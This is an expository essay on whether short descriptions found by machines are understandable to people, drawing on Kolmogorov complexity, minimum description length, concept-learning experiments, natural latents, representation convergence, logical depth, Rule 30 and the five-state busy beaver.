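# Whether short descriptions found by machines are intelligible to humans

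## What a short description is, and what counts as understanding it

Scientists prefer short descriptions. A table of the heights from which someone dropped a ball and the times it took to land may have hundreds of rows, and Newton's law replaces nearly all of it with one quadratic equation. Computers now do much of the searching for such descriptions. Programs look for formulas that fit measurements, formal proofs of theorems, and small sets of variables that predict the result of an experiment. Anyone can measure the length of a description by counting its symbols, but a description might in principle be very short and still be impossible for anyone to understand.

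Two different short descriptions fit the digits of pi. The first is a program. Gibbons, in *Unbounded Spigot Algorithms for the Digits of Pi*, gives one that is four lines and fewer than 200 characters long, and that produces digits until the computer runs out of memory. If it is stopped after a million digits, it has reproduced every one exactly. The second description is that each of the ten digits appears about a tenth of the time. Trueb (2016), in *Digit Statistics of the First 22.4 Trillion Decimal Digits of Pi*, checked this across all 22.4 trillion digits and found the counts of single digits, and of two- and three-digit sequences, consistent with equal frequencies at each length.

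The program is a generating rule, a short description from which the data can be reproduced in detail. The remark is a coarse summary that keeps a few quantities and discards the rest, much as a temperature reading of a gas leaves out the position and speed of every molecule. People call both kinds of description "abstract", which hides how differently they work. A million decimal digits, written out one by one, take about 3.32 million bits. Knowing that each digit from 0 to 9 occurred exactly 100,000 times would save about 85 bits and leave roughly 10 to the power 999,974 possible sequences. The program takes under 1,600 bits at eight bits a character, plus about 20 more to specify where to stop, and exactly one sequence fits it.

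To evaluate a claim that a machine has found a "simple description", we need to know whether the description is a coarse summary or a rule that generates the thing described in full. A summary may be easy to grasp because it leaves almost everything out, so a generating rule is the harder test of whether short descriptions are intelligible.

### Measuring shortness

The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that prints the sequence and then halts. Changing the language changes this length by at most a constant. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, explains the idea with three strings of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, so a one-line loop can print it. The second records tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program that prints it is much shorter than the string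 itself. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s, in no particular order, and can be compressed to some fixed fraction of its length.

By this measure, the digits of pi have a short description, like the repeating string, although they look patternless. The program that prints them has a constant size except for the number specifying how many digits to print, which grows very slowly as the sequence lengthens. In principle, the same four lines would print all 314 trillion digits in the data set behind *Can π generate itself?* (2026). A record of rolls of a ten-sided die has the same coarse summary as pi but no short generating rule, so a brief summary doesn't show whether a brief rule exists.

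The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. No program can find that shortest program for every sequence (Grünwald cites the proof). A short formula found by search therefore gives an upper bound on the complexity of the data, and in general nobody can prove that the bound is exact. When a machine is said to have found "the shortest description", this nearly always means the shortest one found so far.

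Practical work uses a more tractable relative, the principle of minimum description length. In its simplest version, the two-part code, one adds two lengths:

L(model) + L(data given model)

and prefers the model with the smallest sum. L(model) is the number of bits it takes to state the model. L(data given model) is the number of bits it then takes to pin down the actual data with the model's help, and for a model that assigns probabilities this equals minus the logarithm, to base 2, of the probability it gave to what happened. Take a string like Grünwald's third, with exactly 2,000 ones and 8,000 zeros, and compare three models of it.

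| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the data given the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair coin | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| A coin that gives 1 a fifth of the time | 7 | 7,219 | 7,226 |
| The whole string, listed | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

Seven bits are enough to specify a frequency to the nearest hundredth. Under the second model, each 1 takes 2.32 bits and each 0 takes 0.32, which gives the 7,219. (The table leaves out the one or two bits needed to specify which model is in use.) The fair-coin model is too simple to shorten the description, and someone who used the full listing would have memorised the data without learning anything from it.

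The best model here is a coarse summary, and the 7,219 bits encode the detail it misses. For pi, the best model is the program, and the second term drops to zero. But a search can only find models that are among its candidates. If the candidates describe only digit frequencies, pi takes 3.32 bits per digit however many digits are encoded, and the search cannot distinguish it from noise. Grünwald accepts that restricted languages will leave some regular sequences uncompressed. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) argues that avoiding this completely would require models that can express any computation.

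### Why learning to predict means learning to compress

Most machine learning systems are trained to predict well, not to be brief. The logarithm in the two-part code connects prediction to compression. Any set of probabilities defines a code in which an outcome with probability p takes about −log p bits. If a learner gave the true outcome a probability of one half, encoding it takes one bit; if it gave one in a thousand, encoding it takes about ten. The usual training score for a neural network that predicts labels or words is this code length averaged over examples, so every improvement in the score also shortens the code for the data.

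Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, explain how this works when the model is a large network whose weights are impractical to send. Alice has a set of labeled images. Bob has the same images without the labels, and both have the same untrained network and training recipe. Alice sends the first batch of labels, encoded using the untrained network's poor predictions. Both then train on that batch, and Alice encodes the next batch using the improved network. They repeat this until she has sent all the labels. The message length is the sum of the prediction losses along the way, so a network that learns quickly gives a short message. At the end, Bob has all the labels and can rebuild the trained network without receiving its weights.

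Part of that message in effect describes the model. To measure that part, Yang and colleagues subtract the length needed to encode the labels with the finished network from the total message length, and call the difference the regret. They prove that for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights, given the shared recipe. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small images, the regret had a correlation of 0.9 or higher with the gap between performance on training images and on new ones.

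This is decent evidence for a pressure towards compression, with two qualifications. First, the pressure acts on the length of the message. A short message can describe a network with an enormous number of weights, because Bob can rebuild them without adding to the message, but anyone who opens the file still has to make sense of all of them. Second, Yang and colleagues note that researchers dispute whether arguments from simplicity apply to networks with far more parameters than they need. More importantly here, neither term of the two-part code depends on whether a person can understand the model, so two models with equal totals score the same even if a schoolchild can follow one and nobody can follow the other.

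### Simulating a model, and seeing where it leads

Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle physics experiment and every chemical reaction. They argue that scientists would gladly use it but would still want to know how it arrives at its answers. What the scientists would be missing is hard to state exactly, but two proposals have proved useful.

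In machine learning, Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates several things people mean when they call a model transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Lipton also counts knowledge of the training procedure, such as a proof that it will settle on a single solution, as a kind of transparency. He thinks no family of models is automatically transparent, since a deep decision tree or a linear formula with thousands of terms may be less transparent than a compact neural network. He concedes that "reasonable" time is subjective, but argues that human capacity is limited enough that the disagreement can only span a few orders of magnitude.

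A person can carry out Gibbons's four-line program without understanding it. The program carries six whole numbers, which start as 1, 0, 1, 1, 3, 3. On each pass it either prints a digit or updates the numbers with one more term of an infinite series. Anyone comfortable with whole-number arithmetic can do this on paper, and five passes yield the digits 3 and 1, but the same person may not know what any of the six numbers stands for. Gibbons's longer version makes this clear. In it, four numbers form a matrix that represents a transformation of the number line, and each term of the series is another such matrix. To get down to four lines, he dropped the matrix entry that is always zero, replaced the list of terms with a counter and merged several definitions. He calls the result "deliberately obscure" and claims only that the longer programs are easy to follow. The example shows that the shorter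 of two programs for the same digits can be harder to understand, but because he shortened it on purpose, to compete with a notoriously terse program in the language C, it doesn't show how often brevity reduces clarity.

The second proposal comes from the philosophy of science. De Regt and Dieks hold that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences in qualitative terms, without exact calculations. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from chemistry. Quantum mechanics governs how molecules bond, but chemists can solve its equations exactly only for the smallest molecules. Instead, they picture the regions where electrons are likely to be, consider whether two molecules can turn so that those regions overlap, and judge from the picture whether the molecules will react.

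Krenn and colleagues like this criterion partly because an outside observer can test it by looking at what scientists manage to do with an idea. De Regt and colleagues call it a sufficient but not necessary condition, designed for quantitative theories, and they expect other fields to need other tests. For neuroscience, they discuss a version that covers any scientific representation, including models. That version is the right one for a formula or network that a search produces without an accompanying theory.

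### Reading, using and explaining

These criteria suggest three grades of understanding. Reading a description means following each symbol, which is roughly Lipton's simulatability. Using it means foreseeing its consequences without doing the full calculation, as de Regt and Dieks require. Explaining it means saying why it holds. This last demand is familiar in mathematics, where, as de Regt and colleagues point out, only some proofs show why a theorem is true.

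The pi program can be understood in all three ways. The hand calculation above is reading. Using it might go like this. Each term of the series narrows the range in which pi can lie by about half, and each new decimal digit needs a range ten times narrower, so a digit must consume a little over three terms on average. Someone who sees that knows, without running anything, that a million digits will take more than three million terms. Explaining it starts from Leibniz's series, π/4 = 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − …, which a method of Euler's turns into

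π = 2 + 1/3 (2 + 2/5 (2 + 3/7 (2 + …)))

Every layer of brackets maps the interval from 3 to 4 onto a smaller interval inside it. Once both ends of the remaining interval have the same next digit, no later term can change that digit, so the program can print it.

A child can read the coarse summary, that the digits of pi occur equally often, and can use it to guess that the first million digits contain about 100,000 sevens, but nobody can explain it. Émile Borel proposed in 1909 that each digit has a long-run frequency of exactly one tenth. Mathematicians still cannot prove this, as *Digits of pi* (2025) recounts, even though they completely understand the rule that generates the digits. The grades of understanding therefore apply to a particular description of a subject rather than to the subject as a whole.

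Explaining a description of nature also requires relating it to the system it describes. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, distinguishes understanding of a model, which is grasping the function it computes, from understanding with a model, which is using it to learn about the system behind the data. Someone can know exactly how a fitted formula behaves without knowing why the measurements follow it.

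Some philosophers would not separate shortness from understanding this sharply. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites Wilkenfeld's theory that understanding is a kind of information compression, and presents it as complementary to de Regt's account. The theory has some merit, since a person who grasps a principle no longer has to remember each case. But someone can memorize Gibbons's four lines and still be unable to predict anything about what they do. If understanding is compression, then the amount a person must hold in mind to answer questions about the subject has to be small, and counting symbols on the page does not measure that amount.

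### Intelligible to whom

Whether a description is intelligible depends on the reader. De Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, make context central to their criterion and say that the theories that satisfy it can change over time. *A Precipice Below Which Lies Absurdity?* (2018) says that a theory is intelligible to scientists whose skills are attuned to its qualities. Even specialists in neighbouring areas can fail to understand each other's work. De Regt and colleagues describe one group of earth scientists who study whether a fork in a river is stable and another who study how rivers abandon their channels. The two processes are closely connected, but the groups have no common understanding of them because each body of work requires background and skills that the other group lacks.

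Intelligibility is relative in this way, but it is more than a feeling. Räz requires that a grasp of a model be something people can teach, acquire and verify in one another, and he treats it as a matter of degree. Anyone who reports that a formula is unintelligible should therefore say who tried to understand it, with what training and for how long. Most people who have never seen Haskell, the language Gibbons used, cannot understand his program in an afternoon, but they probably could after a week with his article.

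The claim that nobody understands a description yet needs different evidence from the claim that nobody can. A survey of the people who have tried can support the first claim. Failed attempts, however many, only weakly support the second, because it covers every notation and course of training that anyone might devise. The second claim is easiest to defend for reading, because a model can have more steps than anyone could work through in a lifetime. It is much harder to defend for using and explaining, because a new picture or concept can let people skip the steps, as orbitals did for chemists who could not solve the equations.

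## How the length of a description depends on its language

Gibbons's program for pi takes four lines because Haskell already has whole-number arithmetic and lets a function call itself. On a machine with neither, the same method would take many more lines, and in a language with a built-in command for printing pi, the program would be one word. So a description has a length only relative to a language. Defenders of Kolmogorov complexity usually answer this objection with a theorem from the 1960s.

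### The invariance theorem

Take two programming languages, A and B, each able to express any computation, and let p be the shortest program in B that prints some object x. To print x in A, a programmer can write an interpreter for B, which is an A program that runs B programs, and attach p to it. The combined program is as long as the interpreter and p together, so

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

where K_A(x) and K_B(x) are the Kolmogorov complexities of x in the two languages and c is the length of the interpreter. The same construction works in the other direction with an interpreter for A written in B. The two shortest lengths therefore never differ by more than the longer of the two interpreters, and the interpreters stay the same whatever x is.

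When an object is large, changing the language adds little to the description compared with the object's size. If the interpreter takes 10,000 bits, the change can lengthen Gibbons's program from 1,600 bits to 11,600 at most. That is still about a third of one percent of the 3.32 million bits in a list of the first million digits of pi, so the digits can be greatly compressed in either language.

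The invariance theorem does not determine which of two small formulas is shorter in another language. Suppose formulas of 50 and 60 bits fit the same data, and an interpreter for the first language takes 10,000 bits to write in the second. In the second language, the formulas could take up to 10,050 and 10,060 bits respectively, so either could be the shorter. The same would be true with a 2,000-bit interpreter. Anyone who prefers the longer formula can also add a one-symbol abbreviation for it to the language and then call it the simplest. Many of the formulas and axioms that people hope to understand are about this small, so which of them counts as simplest depends on the choice of language.

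### One rule in two notations

A rule of logic makes the effect easy to check by hand. The connective NAND, written as a vertical stroke, makes a|b false when a and b are both true, and true otherwise. NAND alone is enough to express every rule that combines true and false statements, and the physicist Stephen Wolfram used it to write a single axiom for the whole of that logic. In English, "a and b differ" takes one word besides the names of the two statements. In NAND it becomes

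(a|(a|b))|(b|(a|b))

with five operators. A reader can follow every symbol and confirm all four cases (if a and b are both true, a|b is false, both outer brackets are true, and the whole is false) without noticing that the formula means "differ".

The penalty grows quickly for longer rules. Stating that an odd number of eight things are true takes seven operators if the notation has a symbol for "differ". Replacing each of those symbols with the NAND formula raises the total to 215, because each of the two parts being compared appears three times in the formula. If the writer can name a|b once and reuse the name, each "differ" takes four NANDs and the total falls to 28. The invariance theorem relies on being able to state a definition once and refer back to it. Plain formulas don't allow this, so moving between two notations for them can multiply the length, whereas the theorem would allow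 only an addition.

The concepts a person already has act as a second language, and restating a machine's description in them takes extra length. Much of that length goes to defining vocabulary, which later descriptions can reuse. If one new concept takes 500 bits to define and a hundred formulas use it, the definition adds an average of five bits to each. A single formula in an unfamiliar vocabulary needs the most extra length, because no other formulas share its definitions. Physics students spend a long time learning calculus because it makes so many laws shorter to state.

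### Which rules are short for people

If people learn short rules more easily than long ones, their mistakes should contain clues about the language in which they measure length. In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), Feldman asked 215 people to learn species of imaginary amoebas. The amoebas varied in up to four features of their nuclei (number, size, shape and shading), each with two possible values. For each species, a computer showed every possible amoeba on one screen for 10 to 20 seconds, sorted into members and non-members. It then showed them one at a time for the participant to classify.

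The experiment's 41 types of rule covered every logically distinct rule with three or four features and two, three or four members. Feldman scored each by the number of letters in the shortest equivalent formula he could find using only "and", "or" and "not". Accuracy fell steadily as that number rose. The number of letters, together with whether members or non-members were the smaller group, explained about half the variation in accuracy. He concluded that the difficulty of a concept reflects its "intrinsic mathematical complexity" more than any peculiarity of human minds. Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called the result important but noted how restricted the domain was.

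Six of the types, each with three features and four members, have been a standard test since Roger Shepard and two colleagues studied them in 1961. People find type I easiest, then type II, then types III, IV and V, which are about equally hard, and then type VI. Feldman's lengths reproduce that order exactly, but he used approximate methods to find them because finding a shortest formula is computationally intractable in general. *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts* (Vigo, 2006) gives shorter formulas for some of the six. With the corrected lengths, the predicted order no longer matches the observed one.

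Feldman's formula for type III, "not a, and not both b and c; or else a and c without b", has six letters, but "neither a nor c; or else c without b" picks out the same four amoebas with four. Type III therefore needs as many letters as type II, although people find type II easier. The table gives the number of letters Feldman reported for each type, the true minimum, and the minimum if the language also has a symbol for "differ".

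| Type | Members are those with | Feldman's length | Shortest with and, or, not | Shortest with "differ" added | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | no a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| II | a and b both present or both absent | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| III | no b if c is present, no a if c is absent | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0.87 |
| IV | at most one of a, b and c | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0.87 |
| V | a exactly when both b and c are present | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0.71 |
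| VI | an even number of a, b and c | 10 | 10 | 3 | 0 |

Adding one symbol to the language shortens the description of type VI from ten letters to three. Type VI is the hardest concept for people, yet its description is now shorter than those of types III and IV. It is difficult to call a concept's complexity intrinsic if a single symbol can change it this much.

The last column uses an alternative measure that Vigo (2009) proposed in *Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept learning* after finding that 9 of Feldman's 41 lengths were not minimal. Each feature in turn is flipped in every member of the category, and the fraction that are still members is recorded. The measure is the distance from zero to the point whose coordinates are the three fractions. For type I, flipping a expels every member, while flipping b or c expels none, so the fractions are 0, 1 and 1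 and the distance is 1.41. For type VI, every flip expels every member, giving 0. The measure, which doesn't involve formulas, falls as difficulty rises, with types III, IV and V close together.

That doesn't refute the idea that people compress. Feldman's lengths came from factoring formulas by rule of thumb, and they fit the data better than the true minima do, as one would expect if people also simplify by rule of thumb and stop before reaching the shortest formula. *Complexity minimization in rule-based category learning* (2007) offers some support, with evidence that people use rules that are longer than necessary. Whether or not people compress, the shortest formula in a logician's notation is an imperfect guide to what they find simple.

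### Inferring the language from the mistakes

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, used this dependence on language to study people's mental vocabulary. If people found "a or b, but not both" as easy as "a or b", that would suggest that their mental vocabulary has a basic term for the first. Each candidate vocabulary predicts its own pattern of errors, so an experimenter can look for the vocabulary that best predicts the errors people make.

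Piantadosi and colleagues recruited 1,596 people online to work out the meaning of "wudsy", a word in an alien language. Each participant saw 25 sets of one to five coloured shapes, judged which objects in each set were wudsy, and then saw the right answers, which stayed on the screen. Across the experiment the word had 108 meanings, from "circle" to "the same shape as one of the largest objects". The researchers then built a model learner that assigns probabilities to rules in a given vocabulary, favouring short rules at the start, and updates those probabilities after each set. They fitted the model to people's responses on one sequence of examples and tested it on another. The table shows four of the versions they tested on rules without quantifiers such as "all" and "exists".

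| Vocabulary of the model learner | Score on new data (closer to zero is better) | Variation in single responses explained | Variation in average difficulty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| and, or, not, implies, if and only if | −16,297 | 88% | 60% |
| and, or, not | −16,427 | 87% | 70% |
| NAND only | −16,816 | 84% | 61% |
| the first vocabulary, with no preference for short rules | −19,122 | 77% | 6% |

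The richest vocabulary scored best. Its lead over NAND was statistically significant, but its leads over plain "and", "or" and "not" and over three other vocabularies were not. "If and only if" means that two statements are both true or both false, so it is the negation of "differ". Adding it helped most on rules like "circle or blue, but not both", though even there the gain was small.

The preference for short rules matters much more than the choice of connectives. Without that preference, the model explains almost none of the differences in difficulty between concepts, but a model limited to NAND explains them about as well as the best model. This is probably because NAND lengthens "and" and "or" equally, to three operators each, so many simple rules stay in the same order of length. The case against NAND as a language of thought therefore depends on the details of people's individual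 answers. Piantadosi and colleagues also point out that people can represent NAND, and that another task or some preparation might lead them to use it.

Some rules with short English descriptions were very hard to discover. "Exactly one element is blue" was among the hardest in the experiment, and only a few participants reached high accuracy on it, although anyone who hears the phrase can apply it immediately. These experiments measure how easily people find a rule from examples, which is harder than reading or using a rule that somebody else has found. They provide little evidence about whether people can work with a model that a machine gives them, which other experiments test directly.

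The human vocabulary also changes with experience. Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2021), in *A theory of memory for binary sequences*, argue that people mentally compress sequences of two symbols to remember them. *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* describes two related experiments. In one, Mathy and Feldman found that people remember lists of digits better when the lists contain rising or falling runs. In the other, Brady and colleagues showed people four circles for one second, each with two coloured rings, and asked them to recall a ring. Some pairs of colours appeared more often than others. People recalled the colours in the frequent pairs better, and the estimated number of items they could hold in memory rose during the experiment. If they were learning to store a frequent pair as one unit, they were adding a word to their language, which shortened descriptions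 that used it. The length added by translating a machine's description into human terms may therefore be overestimated if it is measured before people have trained with the machine's concepts.

### When another learner's concepts must translate

Translating a machine's description into human terms would add little to its length if machines and people ended up with the same concepts. The researcher John Wentworth calls a version of this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis, which says that a wide range of minds that learn about the same environment will come to use roughly the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) offer some everyday support for it in *Natural Latents*. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what a word could refer to. Neural networks appear to contain many concepts that people recognise, and engineers can sometimes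 graft parts of one network onto another.

None of this guarantees that any particular concept will translate, because two models can make identical predictions with completely different internal variables. Wentworth and Lorell looked for conditions that do guarantee it. They consider two learners who assign the same probabilities to a set of observations, divided into at least two parts, X₁ and X₂. Each learner explains the connection between the parts with latent variables, quantities that the learner computes internally and that nobody labelled in the data. A latent variable is natural if it meets two conditions:

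- Mediation: once the variable is known, X₁ carries no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out the variable, and so is X₂ alone.

Temperature meets both conditions for two well-separated regions of a gas in equilibrium. Either region is enough to determine the temperature, and someone who knows it learns nothing more about the molecules in one region by inspecting those in the other.

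Wentworth and Lorell prove that if the first learner's variable is natural, it is a function of whatever variables the second learner uses, provided those also satisfy mediation. Anything that can be computed from either region alone, such as the temperature, is information the regions share. By mediation, all shared information passes through the second learner's variables, so those variables must determine the temperature too. Conversely, a variable that translates in every case must satisfy the redundancy condition, which means it can be computed from each region by itself, because the second learner might have used the complete state of either region as its latent variable. Both results are robust to small errors in the conditions.

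The assumptions limit how much this helps translate machine discoveries. The two learners must already agree in their predictions about the observations, but people usually study a machine's model because it predicts something they can't. A natural latent also may not exist. An exact one exists only when some quantity can be computed from either part of the observations and the parts are independent once that quantity is fixed. Wentworth and Lorell say the interesting cases are usually approximate.

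Even where the theorem applies, it does not limit the length of the translation. Suppose that one learner stores the temperature as a number and another stores it in encrypted form. The temperature is still a function of what the second learner stores, as the theorem requires, but recovering it without the key could take longer than anyone has. The theorem does not guarantee that the function is short to write down or quick to compute, and whether a person can use the translation depends on both.

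Natural latents can be generating rules as well as coarse summaries like temperature. For example, a learner could know that some program from a long list produced a sequence but not know which one. Let X₁ be the first million digits and X₂ the second million. The program determines both blocks, so mediation holds. If no two programs on the list agree on either block, each block identifies the program, so redundancy holds as well. The identity of the program is then a natural latent, and another learner who makes the same predictions and satisfies mediation must have variables that determine it.

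Here the two learners are certain to share only which program produced the digits. One might represent it by Gibbons's four lines and the other by his longer version, which is easier to follow. Once a learner knows which quantity another means by a coarse summary such as temperature, little translation remains, but a learner who knows which rule generated the digits may still have most of the work of making it intelligible left to do.

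### Whether neural networks converge

The natural latents results are about idealised learners. For real networks, the best-known claim of convergence is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it as the claim that increasingly capable models converge toward a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they differ in design, training data, or whether they process images or text. To test this, researchers give two networks matching inputs, such as pictures and their captions, and compare the networks' internal activity. One measure counts how often the two networks agree on an item's nearest neighbours. Others, such as centered kernel alignment, compare the whole pattern of similarities between items.

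Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that large networks can appear to converge by chance. Global measures such as centered kernel alignment give even unrelated networks a positive score, which grows with the networks' width (the number of values in each layer). Depth also raises scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. For two networks with 24 layers each, that is the best of 576 comparisons. Measures that count shared nearest neighbours are less affected by width. With ten neighbours among 1,024 items, chance agreement is about one percent however wide the networks are.

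To correct for chance, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing between the two sets of inputs many times and recorded the scores. Where a study reported the best match between layers, they also took the best match in each shuffle. After this correction, the convergence in global measures largely disappeared. The networks still agreed on each input's nearest neighbours, but not on the distances to them. Gröger and colleagues proposed a weaker, "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on which inputs are near each other.

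The correction is now in dispute. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that applying it to the best match over layers can remove the global trend, so they regard global convergence as an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* points out that the global and local measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between their results hard to interpret. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the hypothesis needs a stronger account of what a representation is about, because without one a spurious correlation could be mistaken for a representation. Agreement on neighbours is the safest finding at present, but it is much weaker than a shared set of concepts.

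Translation into human terms requires people to be among the learners that converge. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses the hypothesis to predict that, if brains share the common representation, whatever pushes models toward it should also make their activity more like brain activity. Confirming this prediction would be encouraging for everyday concepts, but it would be weaker evidence about a concept that no person has yet. Gröger and colleagues also note that earlier work attributes convergence partly to shared training data. Networks trained on pictures that people took and captions that people wrote have had much more opportunity to pick up human categories than a program that searches for formulas in raw measurements.

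The convergence results also describe relations among items without identifying the rule that produces those relations. Two networks could give every picture the same neighbours and still compute them in different ways.

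## Short rules whose consequences take long to work out

People can restate a rule entirely in familiar concepts and still be unable to predict what it does. Some rules fit on one line and use only multiplication and division, yet the only known way to find out what follows from them is to carry out the steps. Logical depth and computational irreducibility both describe this situation. The first is a definition supported by theorems, while the second is mostly a conjecture about how typical systems behave.

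### Logical depth

In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett defined an object's logical depth as roughly the running time that a near-shortest program needs to print it. Grünwald's repeating string and his record of coin tosses are both shallow, because a loop prints the first quickly and a program that lists the tosses prints the second just as quickly. A deep object has a short description, but every description close to the shortest takes a long time to produce the object.

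"Near-shortest" means that the program may exceed the minimum length by some stated number of bits. Without this allowance, an object's depth could depend on a slow program that happened to be one bit shorter than a fast one. *what increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012) explains that the allowance keeps the measure stable under small changes to the object or the computer. The allowance also makes it possible to prove a slow growth law: a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. The theorem is about strings and programs. Bennett illustrates it with a bottle of sterile nutrient, which does not turn into bacteria by itself, but he calls the law "putative" when he applies it to physical complexity.

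If an object is deep, no person or computer can produce it quickly from any near-shortest description, though a longer description may still allow it. The programs that people use to compute trillions of digits of pi are longer than Gibbons's four-line program and much faster. Showing that a particular object is deep would require ruling out every fast program of nearly minimal length, which in practice is usually as hopeless as finding the shortest program.

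### Computational irreducibility and Rule 30

Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can work out its result with much less effort than it takes to run it step by step. Complexity theorists have proved that some computations have no large shortcut. Wolfram conjectures, much more broadly, that irreducibility is typical of systems whose behaviour looks complicated, even when their rules are very simple. Nobody has proved this conjecture, and a proof would first require a precise definition of "looks complicated". Wolfram has also used irreducibility to account for the opacity of a computer-found proof.

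His favourite example is Rule 30, a cellular automaton, which is a row of cells that all update together. Each new cell is

left XOR (centre OR right)

where the three words refer to cells in the row above, and XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ. Wolfram, in *Logic, Explainability and the Future of Understanding*, recalls his surprise in the early 1980s that rules this simple could produce very complex behaviour. The table starts from a single 1 with 0s on both sides, and compares Rule 30 with an even shorter rule, left XOR right.

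| Row | Rule 30 | Its centre cell | Left XOR right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 111 | 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 11001 | 0 | 10001 |
| 3 | 1101111 | 1 | 1010101 |
| 4 | 110010001 | 1 | 100000001 |
| 5 | 11011110111 | 1 | 10100000101 |

The shorter rule has a shortcut that lets anyone work out some distant rows without running it. After two rows, the contributions in the middle cancel, leaving a single 1 two places to each side of the start. The same cancellation works for jumps of two places, then four, and so on. After 1,048,576 rows (2 to the power 20), exactly two cells are 1, each 1,048,576 places from the start. The OR in Rule 30 prevents this cancellation.

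Parts of Rule 30's pattern are still easy to predict, so whether the rule is irreducible depends on which question one asks about it. From row 2 on, every row begins with 110, and the fourth cell alternates between 0 and 1. Each cell depends only on cells in the row above that are no further from the left edge than it is, so the values at any fixed distance from that edge must eventually repeat in a cycle. But the centre cell is one place further from the edge in each new row, so these cycles don't help to predict it. Calculating its value in row one million directly takes on the order of a trillion cell updates.

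### A machine that halts after 47 million steps

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that works on an endless tape of cells. At each step it reads the current cell and, depending on its state, writes a symbol, moves one cell left or right, and changes state. In one version of the busy beaver game, which Tibor Radó invented in 1962, every machine starts on a tape of 0s, and players look for the machine with a given number of states that runs longest before it halts. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found this five-state machine by computer search:

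| State | If the cell is 0 | If the cell is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, go right, state B | write 1, go left, state C |
| B | write 1, go right, state C | write 1, go right, state B |
| C | write 1, go right, state D | write 0, go left, state E |
| D | write 1, go left, state A | write 1, go left, state D |
| E | halt | write 0, go left, state A |

About 16.7 trillion rule tables exist for two-symbol Turing machines with five states, so 44 bits are enough to pick one out. One of these machines, the busy beaver champion, halts after 47,176,870 steps when started on a blank tape. A person who carried out one step a second, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about six and a half years to follow it.

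Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this machine the winner. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof that an online collaboration completed in 2024. The proof is written in Coq, a program that checks every logical step. After the collaborators removed duplicates and tables that differ only in entries the machine never reaches, 181,385,789 machines remained, and the proof determines whether each one halts. General methods settled all but 13, which needed individual proofs. One of these proofs is almost 7,000 lines long.

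None of this was necessary to understand the winner. Marxen and Buntrock had shown that it halts by simulating it, and in 1993 Pascal Michel found a much better description, as Brubaker, in *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra*, recounts. The machine keeps returning to state A just to the left of an unbroken block of 1s, with the rest of the tape blank. At those moments only the number of 1s matters. Call it x. In its first fifteen steps, for example, the machine writes six 1s and moves to the left of them, so x goes from 0 to 6. In general, x changes like this:

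| Remainder when x is divided by 3 | Next x | Machine steps, where k is x/3 rounded down |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (5x + 18)/3 | 5k² + 19k + 15 |
| 1 | (5x + 22)/3 | 5k² + 25k + 27 |
| 2 | halt | 6k + 12 |

From 0, the values are 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1,584, 2,646, 4,416, 7,366 and 12,284. The last value leaves a remainder of 2, so the machine halts. The fifteen rounds take 47,176,870 steps in total, and 64 percent of those steps occur in the round that starts from 7,366.

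Michel's map reduced six years of work to an hour with pencil and paper. It also lets people use the rule in de Regt and Dieks's sense, because they can see that each round multiplies x by about 5/3 and takes nearly three times as many steps as the one before. The running time therefore depends almost entirely on when remainder 2 first appears.

The map does not explain why remainder 2, the halting case, appears so late. It should turn up after about three tries, and for most starting numbers it does. Whether a number avoids it for fourteen rounds depends only on the number's remainder on division by 3 to the power 14, which is 4,782,969. Of those possible remainders, exactly 2 to the power 14, or 16,384, avoid it for all fourteen rounds. That is one in 292, and 0 happens to be among them. Nobody has offered a reason for this beyond the calculation itself. Selection is part of the explanation,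 since people who search millions of machines for the longest run are likely to find one to which something improbable happened, but it does not explain why it happened to this particular machine.

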